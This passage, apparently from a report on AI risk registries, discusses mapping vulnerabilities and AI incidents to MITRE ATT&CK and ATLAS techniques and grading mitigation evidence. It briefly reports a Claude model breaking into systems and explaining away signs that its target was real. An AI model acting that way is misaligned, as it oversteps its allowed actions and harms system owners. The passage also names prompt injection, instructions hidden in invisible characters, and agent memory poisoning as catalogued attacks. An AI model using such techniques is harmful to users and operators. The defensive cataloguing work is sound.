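Suppose one pattern has a similarity of 0.8 and a keyword score of 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 1.0 (these numbers are invented). Their combined scores are 0.38 and 0.85, so the second pattern ranks well above the first because its name appears in the description, even though its general meaning is less similar.

The keyword search helps with short, specific descriptions. CVE-1999-0906 is a buffer overflow that an attacker triggers through an environment variable, a setting that programs read from the operating system. CAPEC has a pattern for this specific attack, which ThreatLinker ranked first and the two language models without keywords ranked 60th. But the keyword search can also promote irrelevant patterns when a description mentions several attacks. And because ThreatLinker only matches descriptions to CAPEC patterns, most of which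 have no link to ATT&CK, a defender who wants an ATT&CK technique still has to work out which one fits the pattern.

The last step, human review, is the easiest to underestimate. The software suggested 150 CVEs for one technique, "Steal Web Session Cookie". A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need five hours.

### Scores against an incomplete answer key

Researchers test such tools by comparing their suggestions with links that people have recorded. Some of the scores look excellent. In the table, F1 combines the share of suggestions that are right with the share of right answers that the tool finds, and its maximum is 1.

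| Study | Task | Answer key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othman and colleagues, 2024 | Technique to CVEs | MITRE's pages: 100 techniques, 685 CVEs | F1 of 0.85 |
| Othman and colleagues, 2025 | Technique to CVEs | MITRE's pages: 100 techniques, 610 CVEs | F1 of 0.89 for the best of 14 models |
| Ciavotta and colleagues | CVE to attack patterns | About 65 pairs from CAPEC's own examples | 81% of the pairs in the top ten |
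| Ciavotta and colleagues | CVE to attack patterns | 223 pairs that experts checked | Over 70% of the pairs in the top ten |
| Radaideh and Khreis | CVE to techniques | Expert links for 45 exploited CVEs | A right technique in the top ten for 58% of CVEs |
| Radaideh and Khreis | CVE to techniques | Expert links for 419 exploited CVEs | First suggestion right for 51.8% of CVEs |

The F1 of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because Othman and colleagues count a technique as a success if the tool finds even one of its known CVEs. For "Steal Web Session Cookie", it found 124 of 125. For the technique of dumping passwords from an operating system, the 2024 version suggested 37 CVEs that overlapped very little with the known ones, yet this counts as a success too. Averaged over techniques, the tool found 56 percent of the known links, and 61 percent of its suggestions were known links.

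Their definitions also leave out failures where a technique has known CVEs but the tool suggests only other ones. Such a technique counts as neither a success nor an error. Two of the 14 models had identical results, with perfect recall, 66.5 percent precision and an F1 of 0.80, as one would expect from models that suggest something for every technique. A fair baseline for the 0.89 is therefore probably around 0.80, not zero.

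The answer key has errors. Othman and colleagues illustrate it with a technique in which attackers put a malicious program where Windows will look for a legitimate one. They trace this technique to CVE-2022-4826, a cross-site scripting flaw in a WordPress plugin for showing tooltips. The flaw has no obvious connection to how Windows finds programs, so a tool that correctly left out this link would lose credit.

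Missing links in the answer key are a larger problem than false ones. If most true links are unrecorded, a good tool will suggest many of them, and scoring against the answer key will count each one as an error. Othman and colleagues checked for this. Of the 2,230 links their tool suggested, 434 (about 19 percent) were not on MITRE's pages. Two of the researchers read those 434 and judged 275 to be real and 159 to be wrong. By their judgment, only about 7 percent of the suggestions were errors.

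This is encouraging, but the two researchers judged the links only by comparing descriptions, just as the software had. A flaw can sound like a technique without being useful to someone carrying it out. Three of the suggested links, for the technique of collecting data from shared network drives, later appeared in MITRE's repositories, which provides some independent support. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (Othman, 2026) also tests the method on news reports of real attacks. Again, a report counts as matched if any of the predicted CVEs appears in it.

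The experts who built the larger key for ThreatLinker worked more carefully. Two of them judged each pair independently, and two supervisors settled their disagreements. But the key marks only 223 pairs for 160 CVEs, or about 1.4 right answers each, so even a perfect tool that listed ten patterns per CVE would have about 86 percent of its answers marked wrong. Ciavotta and colleagues make much the same point when they call their low precision conservative. They also warn that their CVEs are not a random sample. A random selection was mostly cross-site scripting and SQL injection, so they picked a more varied set, which leans toward patterns that are easy to recognize from a description.

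The expert links for exploited flaws seem to be the hardest test. The best of six small models, a general-purpose one called MiniLM, ranked a correct technique first for only 11 percent of the 45 CVEs. MiniLM had come tenth of 14 against MITRE's pages. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks ran in opposite directions and Othman and colleagues had trained the model further, but they are a poor guide to which model a registry should choose. Gemma-4 26B, a larger language model, did much better, at 51.8 percent, without any training for the task, and today's strongest models are far more capable.

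Radaideh and Khreis trained a classifier on their 191,000 pairs, and it scored 0.757 on pairs they had held back. But nearly all the pairs came from the chain of weakness types and attack patterns, so the score mostly measures how well the classifier learned to imitate that chain, including its mistakes.

These findings support having software suggest candidate links for an AI registry and having a person approve each one. However, none of the studies tested links from AI hazards to AI attack techniques. AI registries also have far fewer recorded links than software databases, so their answer keys would be even worse.

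### What ATLAS covers

ATLAS has grown quickly. It had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021, according to MITRE (2021), and 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in its data file of May 27, 2026. EC-Council, a training company, gives a higher count of 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques. The 625 techniques that people quote for an older version of ATT&CK likewise combine 201 techniques and 424 sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so any count soon goes out of date.

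Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence that it works:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise, which is an authorized mock attack, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The ATLAS website now lets readers filter techniques by grade. These grades are useful, but they apply to a technique in general, so an editor should not copy them to her own links. For example, if somebody has used indirect prompt injection against one product, the technique is graded "realized", but the link between indirect prompt injection and EchoLeak would still rest on a demonstration by researchers.

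Before September 2025, ATLAS had no separate entries for planting false information in the memory of an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf), finding out which tools an agent can use, or stealing data by making the agent use those tools. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one collaboration with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with a particular focus on agents and language models. Someone who searched for these attacks a year or two earlier could have found them in research papers and product demonstrations but not in ATLAS.

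To look for remaining gaps, an editor could compare ATLAS with a taxonomy built from research. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft (Hamin, 2026), sorts attacks by type of machine learning, stage in a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and takes its terms from the research literature. Its categories won't match ATLAS techniques one to one. NIST's "data poisoning" is close to the ATLAS technique "Poison Training Data", but its "privacy breach" is a kind of result that an attacker might achieve in several ways. An attack in the NIST draft with no obvious counterpart in ATLAS is worth a closer look, though ATLAS may include it under another name.

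Other absences are deliberate. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so it has little on scams that use AI to imitate a relative's voice. MITRE's separate fraud framework would be a better place to look. It also wouldn't make sense for ATLAS to include a technique for Claude's habit of explaining away signs that its target was real, because that habit helped cause the break-ins but nobody was using it as a method of attack.

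### Overlaps between ATLAS and ATT&CK

Much of ATLAS's structure comes from ATT&CK. In 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from version 9 of ATT&CK, along with several techniques. Names such as "Valid Accounts" and "Active Scanning" still appear in both.

In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", but the ATLAS data file from May still has "Defense Evasion". A link marking the two "Defense Evasion" tactics as equivalent would have been correct in March but wrong in May, even though the ATLAS tactic had not changed.

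They also overlap more than before. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK, version 20, added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. In the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees counts nine additions, including AI prompt injection. Prompt injection had already appeared in ATT&CK that spring, but a search of technique names alone would have missed it. According to a passage on invisible text characters in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's comparison of ATT&CK versions, attackers may use these characters to hide instructions to an AI in an email or document.

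As a result, two registries can now link the same prompt injection to different catalogues, and software that compares their identifiers will not match them. A registry can avoid this by linking to both entries, but it should not assume that they mean the same thing, since the ATT&CK entry may be broader or narrower than the other.

### Documented attacks or foreseeable ones

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". This rule is valuable because defenders have limited time, and researchers can invent attacks much faster than anyone can defend against them. If every entry has a real case behind it, a security team knows that its work on a technique addresses something attackers actually do. The rule also makes it possible to study how attacks change. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps a year of attacks in which people misused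 AI onto ATT&CK. The data came from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, according to *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026). Such a study would be much less informative if ATT&CK were full of techniques nobody had used.

But a lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that an AI system is safe. The systems are new, and companies do not always notice attacks or may not report them. The 832 accounts are only those that one company caught. Waiting for an attack can also do harm. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before anyone is known to have used it. A catalogue that accepted only documented attacks could not have included the researchers' findings until the flaw had a victim, which would have delayed help for the makers of similar products. Such a rule would be hard to defend for hazards whose first occurrence could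 be a disaster.

ATLAS accepts both kinds of attack and grades them, which seems the better model for an AI risk registry. However, people drop the grades when they repeat the information. EC-Council describes its 170 ATLAS techniques as ones that attackers use, although two of the three grades require no real attack. A registry can reduce this risk by storing the evidence grade in the link itself, so that any exported data includes it, and by publishing separate counts of observed and foreseeable attacks instead of a single total.

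### How to link a record to a technique

The following procedure combines these findings. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it on AI records.

An editor first decides whether the record involves an attack. The biased sentiment model does not, so the editor can write that no technique applies. The Claude break-ins count as an attack even without an outside attacker. If there is an attack, the editor then chooses a catalogue. ATLAS is the natural choice when an AI system is the target, and ATT&CK when someone uses AI to attack ordinary computers. Some incidents will need both.

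The editor should then read the evidence and link the record directly to techniques, without going through a weakness type. She should note which passage supports each link, such as a line in a log or a step in a researcher's demonstration. If she uses software to suggest techniques, it is best to read the evidence first, since a ranked list makes it tempting to accept the top result. She should not confirm a suggested link if similar wording is the only support for it.

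**The level of detail should match the evidence.** If a news article reports only that somebody "tricked" a chatbot, an editor can choose only the general technique, prompt injection. If researchers explain that the instructions were in an email, the editor can choose the narrower entry for indirect prompt injection. Ciavotta and colleagues suggest a similar approach for CAPEC, using broad patterns for vague CVEs and narrow ones for detailed CVEs. Always choosing the broad entry would make editors agree more often, but it would hide differences that matter to a defender.

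**Every link needs to record the catalogue's version.** The expert links for exploited flaws use ATT&CK 15.1, which MITRE's *Version History* lists as current from April to October 2024. MITRE has published five major releases since then. It keeps the old versions online, so a reader can look up what a technique meant when the link was made. It also publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release, which an editor can use to find and recheck only the links whose techniques have changed.

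If no technique fits, the editor should write "no suitable technique" in the record rather than choose the nearest one. She should also note the date, the version she searched, the closest entry, and why it doesn't fit. This note contains most of what MITRE would need to consider a new entry. Cunningham and Dotter describe how anyone can propose techniques and case studies for ATLAS, so the editor can send the note as a request and store a reference to that request in the record.

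The table applies the procedure to three records from earlier sections and one invented one.

| Record | Is there an attack? | Technique link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, in a demonstration | Exploits: indirect prompt injection (ATLAS) | The researchers' account |
| Claude Opus 4.7 break-in | Yes, with no outside attacker | Was observed in: each intrusion technique the model used (ATT&CK) | Anthropic's transcripts |
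| Sentiment model | No | No technique applies | The report describes ordinary use |
| Invented case from August 2025: an attacker plants false instructions in an agent's memory | Yes | No suitable technique; prompt injection is close but does not cover the lasting effect | The agent's logs |

A month later, the September 2025 release of ATLAS added a sub-technique for poisoning an agent's memory, so the last record would have needed an update. An editor who had logged the request could have found the record in seconds. If she had settled for a link to prompt injection instead, she would have had to reread every record with that link to find the ones that the new sub-technique fit better.

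## Connecting hazards to mitigations

A defender who knows which technique to expect still has to decide what to do about it. Registries list mitigations for this purpose, but a link alone doesn't show whether a mitigation has worked well for years or somebody only guessed that it would help.

### What a mitigation link can mean

A mitigation link can record three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before. The first is that the measure is relevant, meaning that someone who understands the hazard expects it to help. The second is that it worked in a test, meaning that people tried the attack or reproduced the failure with and without the measure and saw a difference. The third is that it worked in use, on a real system with real users and, if the hazard involves an attacker, real attackers.

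A measure that is only relevant to a hazard does not meet the standard proposed earlier for a "reduces" link, so it should get a weaker relation, such as "proposed for".

A mitigation's relevance to a hazard is only weak evidence that it works. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection was obviously relevant to EchoLeak, which still got past it. Test results are limited evidence too. Some of Anthropic's classifiers did well against the Claude break-ins, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Even a year without incidents after a company installs a safeguard can mislead, because it may only mean that nobody attacked.

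News reports of what a company did after an incident do not by themselves show that the measure worked. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from three incident collections, with one news article representing each entry. They used a language model to extract the responses and classified 6,893 of the entries. They warn that a reported response may be only a promise or advice to users, and they did not check whether anyone carried it out or whether it worked. One of their categories is "Avoidance & Denial", and they argue that denials can prolong people's exposure to harm. An editor who entered every reported response as a mitigation would therefore include some that probably made things worse.

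### A few dozen mitigations for hundreds of techniques

ATT&CK lists 44 mitigations for 706 enterprise techniques and sub-techniques, or about one for every 16. It also listed 44 in October 2025, when MITRE counted 11 fewer techniques, and in April 2026, when it counted five fewer.

Detection advice has grown with the techniques. Both of those earlier releases had exactly as many detection strategies as techniques and sub-techniques, so there was apparently one for each. According to MITRE, the current release has 703 detection strategies, three fewer than its total number of techniques and sub-techniques.

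Having few mitigations helps with planning. A company that introduces multi-factor authentication can see every technique it applies to and justify the cost once. But a broad mitigation cannot work equally well against every technique linked to it, as the Cisco password showed. MITRE usually adds a sentence or two on how the mitigation applies to the technique, but does not rate its effectiveness.

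For some techniques, ATT&CK lists no mitigation but includes a standard note that preventive controls can't easily stop the technique because it abuses system features. For example, an intruder who lists the programs running on a computer uses commands that administrators also need. The note is more helpful than an empty field because it directs defenders toward detection.

Some mitigation links contain a similar explanation. Attackers often research a company before they break in, and ATT&CK links many of these research techniques to a mitigation called "Pre-compromise". The text of these links often states that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because it takes place outside the company's defenses. Software that counts links will still record these techniques as mitigated.

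MITRE's release notes for ATT&CK do not include the number of techniques that have no mitigation, which would be useful to know. Anyone could calculate it from the data files, but they would have to decide whether to count "Pre-compromise" as a mitigation.

In ATLAS, too, mitigations are growing more slowly than techniques. Cunningham and Dotter report that a collaboration added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques but just over 10 mitigations. This isn't necessarily a problem, since one mitigation may help against several techniques. But MITRE grades the evidence only for techniques, so an attack that criminals have used may be linked to a defense that nobody has tried.

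### The 831 mitigations in the MIT scan

ATT&CK and ATLAS deal with attackers, so they offer little help with a biased model or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the broadest collection of measures for AI hazards in general. It draws on 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including a NIST profile for generative AI, a draft EU code of practice and a California bill. The researchers extracted 831 mitigations by hand because the language models they tried sometimes invented, merged or left out items.

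They then tried sorting the mitigations by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life cycle, by who carries them out, by the risk they address, and by whether they act on the model or on people. Combining life-cycle stage with the split between technical and human measures fitted the most mitigations. After three rounds of revision, they had four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory |
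|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) |

These add up to 815, or 98 percent of the total. The other 16 include "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into specific actions.

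Whistleblower protection could help with almost any hazard, so a list sorted by risk would have to repeat it everywhere or leave it out. The MIT taxonomy lists it once, where the person responsible for it can find it. An auditor can also go through the taxonomy's 23 subcategories and ask what a company has done about each.

But a practitioner who starts with a hazard doesn't know which of the 23 to consult. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and call mapping mitigations to risks "a critical next step". Many of the measures they found are not linked to a specific risk.

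Much of the information needed for such a mapping already exists. Seven of the 13 documents are classified as explicitly mapping mitigations to risks. They supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations, or 65 percent. Another two, with 221 mitigations, do so implicitly. One document, for example, links a control called "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Somebody would still have to reconcile the documents' different lists of risks.

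Most of the resulting links would only mark a mitigation as relevant to a hazard. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and they included only items that met this definition. However, they did not evaluate whether any of the items is effective, so the items are better described as proposals. The two largest subcategories, testing and risk management, make up 30 percent of the collection, and much of this work only finds problems, such as bias in a model, that someone must still act on.

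The same group, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, wants people to be able to match responses to specific risks. In April 2026 it released a website where users can choose a type of risk and see relevant incidents and governance documents side by side. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that the site leaves readers to draw the connections themselves. They were still exploring a systematic mapping from risks to mitigations.

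The group has also worked with CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, to map more than 1,000 governance documents to risks and other topics, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The mapping helps people find laws that discuss a risk, but those laws may not reduce it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells AI assistants that use its data to separate mitigation actions from evidence that those actions work, a distinction that is also useful for people.

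### Turning mitigation links into risk ratings

Errors in mitigation links do more damage when software uses those links in calculations. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses the links between techniques and mitigations in ATLAS to rate how feasible each attack is against a given AI project. Making assessments consistent and auditable is a sensible aim, because two assessors who fill in a checklist often reach different conclusions and neither can easily show why.

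Their method has three steps. First, an assessor inspects specified files in a project and scores its security controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Second, software combines the controls that correspond to each ATLAS mitigation. Some controls are mandatory, while others are alternatives to one another, so

mitigation strength = the smaller of (weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

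Third, the software rates each technique's feasibility from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest). Huang and colleagues divide the mitigations for a technique into core ones, which block the main mechanism of the attack, and optional ones. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, the technique gets a 3. The technique gets a 0 only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and every optional one has a strength of at least 2.

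The table applies these rules to an invented technique. The project filters its inputs very well (strength 3) but has not restricted what the AI system may do (strength 0), and an attacker can exploit the lack of restrictions.

| Core mitigations linked to the technique | Feasibility rating |
|---|---|
| Input filtering and restricted permissions | 3 |
| Input filtering only, because the other link is missing | 0 |
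| None | Not rated |

Deleting one link moves the technique from the worst rating to the best, although the project is just as easy to attack. A missing link can improve a rating or leave it unchanged, but never worsen it, because each link adds a condition that the project has to meet.

Huang and colleagues include a technique only if at least one of its mitigations corresponds to a control they can check in a project's public files. This left 54 techniques. The ATLAS release of November 2025 had 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, so about 30 or more are missing from the results. The number without any mitigation in ATLAS could be much smaller, since some have mitigations that leave no trace in public files. Excluding techniques with no usable mitigations is better than scoring them. The rules alone would give a technique with no mitigations a 0, because it is trivially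 true that all its core mitigations are at full strength. For the same reason, a mitigation not matched to any control would get a strength of 3.

Linking a technique to a mitigation that barely affects it can also lower the rating. If the only linked mitigation is staff training, for example, a project with excellent training would get a 0 even if training does little against the technique, because the rules measure how fully a project has adopted a mitigation, not how well the mitigation works. A wrong link can also raise the rating. If an editor adds an irrelevant core mitigation that the project lacks, the technique gets a 3, and the developers may waste time on a control that doesn't matter.

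Matching mitigations to controls involves just as much judgment. Huang and colleagues tested three versions of this matching on the same evidence from five open-source projects. Their summary score adds up the ratings and doubles the total, so the maximum is 324. KServe, a program for running AI models, scored 198 under the standard version and 192 when any one control was enough for a mitigation. When every control was mandatory, all five projects, including KServe, scored 324, and simulated improvements to as many as eight controls did not change their scores.

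Huang and colleagues also proved mathematically that the software follows its rules. A solver ran 302 checks for counterexamples and found none, which establishes, for instance, that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. The proof takes the links as given, so it can't reveal a missing one. No one attacked the five projects, either. When the researchers added a code scanner and an automatic inventory of software components to copies of two of them, the rating of one technique in each improved from 1 to 0. This shows that the ratings respond to new evidence of controls, but not that the attacks became harder.

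Even the first step depends partly on the assessor. Two people scored 15 controls in each of two projects. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases and differed by one point in 11 of the other 12. They tended to disagree when a project's documentation described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it.

A registry could still borrow much from this framework. Readers can trace every rating to particular links and files, and the mappings have version numbers and a change log. If a registry calculates similar ratings, it should list the techniques it could not rate alongside those it did.

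### Risks that vendors call inherent to a feature

Sometimes a hazard has no link to a mitigation because the vendor doesn't consider the problem fixable. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors' policies for accepting reports of security flaws. Only 18 percent of the vendors mentioned AI problems. Those that did readily accepted reports of familiar kinds of flaws, but many excluded problems with a model's output.

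| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The study's title comes from Google's explanation of why it handles abuse reports through a separate channel. Google also thinks it may be infeasible to fully mitigate jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. OpenAI excludes model safety issues because they are not isolated flaws that it can fix directly. GitHub accepts some low risks to keep its product usable.

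This reasoning resembles ATT&CK's standard explanation, since in both cases the attacker abuses something that legitimate users need. It is often correct, as when a model that can write persuasive letters can also write persuasive fraudulent ones. But a vendor has an interest in calling a problem inherent to its product, whereas MITRE doesn't sell the systems it describes. An editor who records such a statement should therefore name the vendor as its source.

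The statement "We cannot fix this directly" does not rule out measures that make the problem rarer or less harmful, and vendors that reject jailbreak reports may well use such measures. Anthropic pays researchers to find universal jailbreaks so that it can improve its safeguards. A company can also limit the feature itself, by switching it off for children or requiring a person to approve its output.

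Piao and colleagues examined the kinds of reports vendors accept, which are a poor guide to what vendors do internally. Their comparison with the AI Incident Database still suggests that the problems vendors exclude matter. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41 percent of the incidents involving vendors in the sample, but only 5 percent of vendors accept reports about such content. News coverage probably inflates the 41 percent figure, as they acknowledge. A registry that took its mitigations only from vendors' security pages would have the fewest mitigations for some of the most frequently reported hazards.

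### How to link a record to a mitigation

An editor can avoid most of these problems by recording five things for each link, though this proposal is untested.

Whoever links a mitigation to a hazard should first record which part of the hazard it acts on. A mitigation may prevent the failure, stop it from reaching anyone, or limit the harm afterward. Two mitigations that act on the same part may fail together. The person should then add the evidence, graded as relevant, tested or used, with a reference that readers can check. A mitigation that failed its test should stay in the registry with that result, so that people don't propose it again.

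Third, the editor should record the conditions under which a result was obtained, because it may not carry over to another system. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that a defense that works at one stage in an AI system's life may be useless at another. For instance, screening training data for poisoned examples won't stop a prompt injection once the system is in use. Fourth, the editor should list known failures, including any published bypasses. Last, she should set a review date, and bring it forward if the developer releases a new model or someone finds a new bypass.

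Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that sometimes tells parents to give a child too much medicine, and that the registry lists three measures for this hazard.

| | Warning notice | Dose filter | Pharmacist's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Whether a parent follows a wrong answer | Whether a wrong answer reaches a parent | Whether a wrong answer reaches a parent |
| Evidence | Relevant: a safety guide recommends it | Tested: stopped 90 of 100 wrong answers | Used: 90% fewer wrong answers at six branches than at six similar ones |
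| Conditions | Parents read it | Questions in English | The pharmacy is open |
| Known failures | Nobody has looked | Doses given in spoonfuls | Hurried approvals at busy times |
| Review | June 2027 | At the next model update | June 2027 |

A count of three mitigations, here a pharmacist, a filter and a notice, can overstate how well users are protected. When a parent asks a question in Spanish at ten in the evening, the pharmacist has gone home and nobody has tested the filter in Spanish. Only the notice remains, and there is no evidence that it helps.

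Without any measures, the chatbot gives 50 dangerous answers a month: 20 while the pharmacy is open, 24 in English when it is closed, and 6 in Spanish when it is closed. If the earlier results hold, the pharmacist's check cuts the 20 to 2 and the filter cuts the 24 to between 2 and 3. No measure with evidence behind it reduces the 6 in Spanish. About 10 dangerous answers a month would remain, and the share going to Spanish-speaking parents outside opening hours would rise from 12 percent to more than half.

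Suppose the registry has a second hazard, in which the chatbot recommends recalled medicines. Its only mitigation is an automatic check against the official recall list, which has stopped 98 percent of such recommendations in a year of use. About 20 percent of the dangerous doses still get through, compared with 2 percent of the recalled medicines. A reader who only counts mitigations will wrongly think the overdoses are better controlled, because they have three mitigations and the recalled medicines have one.

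Showing the grades beside the count ("one used, one tested, one relevant") would help, but readers still wouldn't see the gap outside opening hours. The editor should add a line for any situation that no tested measure covers. The pharmacy could then test the filter in Spanish, or have the chatbot decline questions about children's doses when no pharmacist is there to check its answers.

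## Marking why a link is missing

The pharmacy's chatbot had three mitigations listed for its worst hazard, so an editor could describe where each one fell short. Many hazards in a registry will have none listed. An empty mitigation field might mean that people searched for a defense and found none, or that no editor has opened the record. A reader who has to make a decision quickly will probably guess which of these is true.

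A link can be missing for five common reasons.

| Reason for the blank | Example | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | A new record waits in a long queue | The hazard is unimportant |
| Someone looked and found nothing | An editor searched two collections of mitigations without success | No defense exists |
| The link does not apply | The biased sentiment model has no attack technique | The model is safe |
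| Someone is withholding the information | Anthropic did not name the company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into | Nobody was harmed |
| The target catalogue has no entry | ATLAS had no technique for poisoning an agent's memory before September 2025 | Attackers cannot do this |

When readers draw the wrong conclusion from an empty field, their mistake probably depends as much on which field it is as on why it is empty. They can take an empty technique field to mean that a system is safe from attack, an empty severity field to mean that the hazard is minor, and an empty mitigation field to mean that nothing can be done. The last mistake may be the most harmful, because a developer who believes it will stop looking for a defense that may well exist.

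### Two labels for an unknown weakness type

The NVD has long used two placeholders for records without a weakness type. NIST's *NVD CWE Slice* defines "NVD-CWE-noinfo" to mean that there is too little information to classify the flaw, because the details are unknown or unspecified. "NVD-CWE-Other" means that the weakness isn't covered by the subset of CWE that NIST uses.

An analyst who chooses "noinfo" doesn't know what the programmer did wrong, so better evidence would help. One who chooses "Other" may know exactly what went wrong but find no matching type, in which case a longer list of types would help. The two labels look like the same kind of gap in a spreadsheet, and a researcher might reasonably drop both before counting weakness types.

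The subset in that document has about 130 of CWE's 956 types. It has no entry for reusing a nonce, the mistake in the Pion library, or for hidden functionality, the label Cisco gave its own flaw. An analyst who understood the Pion flaw but kept to this list would have had to choose a broader type or "Other". The list also lacks MITRE's type for prompt injection, so a well-understood AI flaw could be labeled "Other" too.

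The meaning of "Other" has also changed. NIST's *NVD CWE Slice Update* explains that the subset originally had 19 types and that NIST greatly expanded it in July 2016. On a record classified before then, "Other" means only that the weakness was not among those 19. The share of "Other" labels could therefore fall because the list grew, even if the flaws did not change.

The label "noinfo" covers both details that nobody knows and details that a vendor knows but hasn't published. A security team can ask the vendor for the second kind, but the label doesn't show which kind is missing.

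### From "Not Scheduled" to "Lowest Priority"

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) quotes the first version of NIST's announcement, which labeled the records it was leaving aside "Not Scheduled". NIST updated the announcement two days later, and it now labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment".

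The first wording is about NIST's work. The second, "Lowest Priority", means that a flaw falls outside NIST's criteria for exploited, federal and critical software, not that an analyst examined it and found it minor. Readers can easily mistake the label for a judgment about the flaw, especially if they routinely rate flaws low, medium or high. A flaw that lets anyone read the files of a small clinic could be labeled "Lowest Priority".

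NIST's backlog gives it good reason to set priorities. It argues that the flaws it leaves aside generally pose less systemic risk, but acknowledges that they may significantly affect individual systems and that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Systemic risk is a sensible measure for a national database, but the clinic is concerned only with the risk to its own systems.

This explanation becomes more misleading as people shorten it. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that NIST wanted to focus on "the ones that are important, not the ones that are unimportant", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Booth was explaining which vulnerabilities NIST would handle first, but someone who heard only that sentence would think NIST had found the rest unimportant.

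The original wording could also mislead, since a reader could take "Not Scheduled" to mean "never". The new phrase at least suggests that enrichment might come later. NIST doesn't explain why it changed the wording. Users can request an analysis by email, but NIST schedules these requests as its resources allow and sets no time limit for handling them. "Not examined by NIST; you can request an analysis" would have been a safer label, since it describes what happened and what the reader can do.

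Programs that download the data through the NVD's API may get a third name. NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, last updated the day before the announcement, lists "Deferred" as the API's equivalent of "Not Scheduled" on the website. The definition also combines flaws outside the NVD's declared scope with flaws that NIST has not prioritized because of limited resources or other concerns. More staff would help only with the second group.

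*The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (jericho.blog, 2026) tracked how many CVEs had the status "Not Scheduled" on NIST's dashboard. The number fell from 123,755 on April 15 to 46,788 on May 7. The blogger, who knows such queues well, could not tell where the other 76,967 had gone or whether anyone was enriching them.

NIST's announcement probably explains the drop. NIST had marked a large group of CVEs as deferred in 2025 and planned to move them to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches. Three of the drops on the dashboard were of 18,835, 19,906 and 19,969 records, which closely resemble batches. The blogger had dismissed the "Modified After Enrichment" count as irrelevant. If this explanation is right, "Not Scheduled" had temporarily included both flaws that NIST had never enriched and flaws whose records had changed after NIST enriched them.

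NIST's *CVE FAQs* gives several more reasons why NVD data can be missing. When the CVE Program rejects a record, NIST removes everything except the description, which then explains the rejection. A company may publicize a CVE number before the CVE Program publishes the record, so a search of the NVD finds nothing. NIST also has no plans to give version 3 severity scores to flaws published before December 20, 2015. Filtering by that score will therefore exclude many old flaws, including some that may still be present on old machines.

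### What tools do with a missing value

Security teams often see vulnerability data through a tool, which has to do something with every blank. Tools handle missing severity scores quite differently.

Trivy, an open-source scanner, checks several sources in turn for a vulnerability's severity rating. According to Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning*, it starts with the rating from the vendor whose advisories it uses. If that vendor gives no rating, Trivy derives one from the vendor's numerical score. Failing that, it uses the NVD's rating or, if the NVD has none yet, another vendor's. It reports "UNKNOWN" only when no source has a rating.

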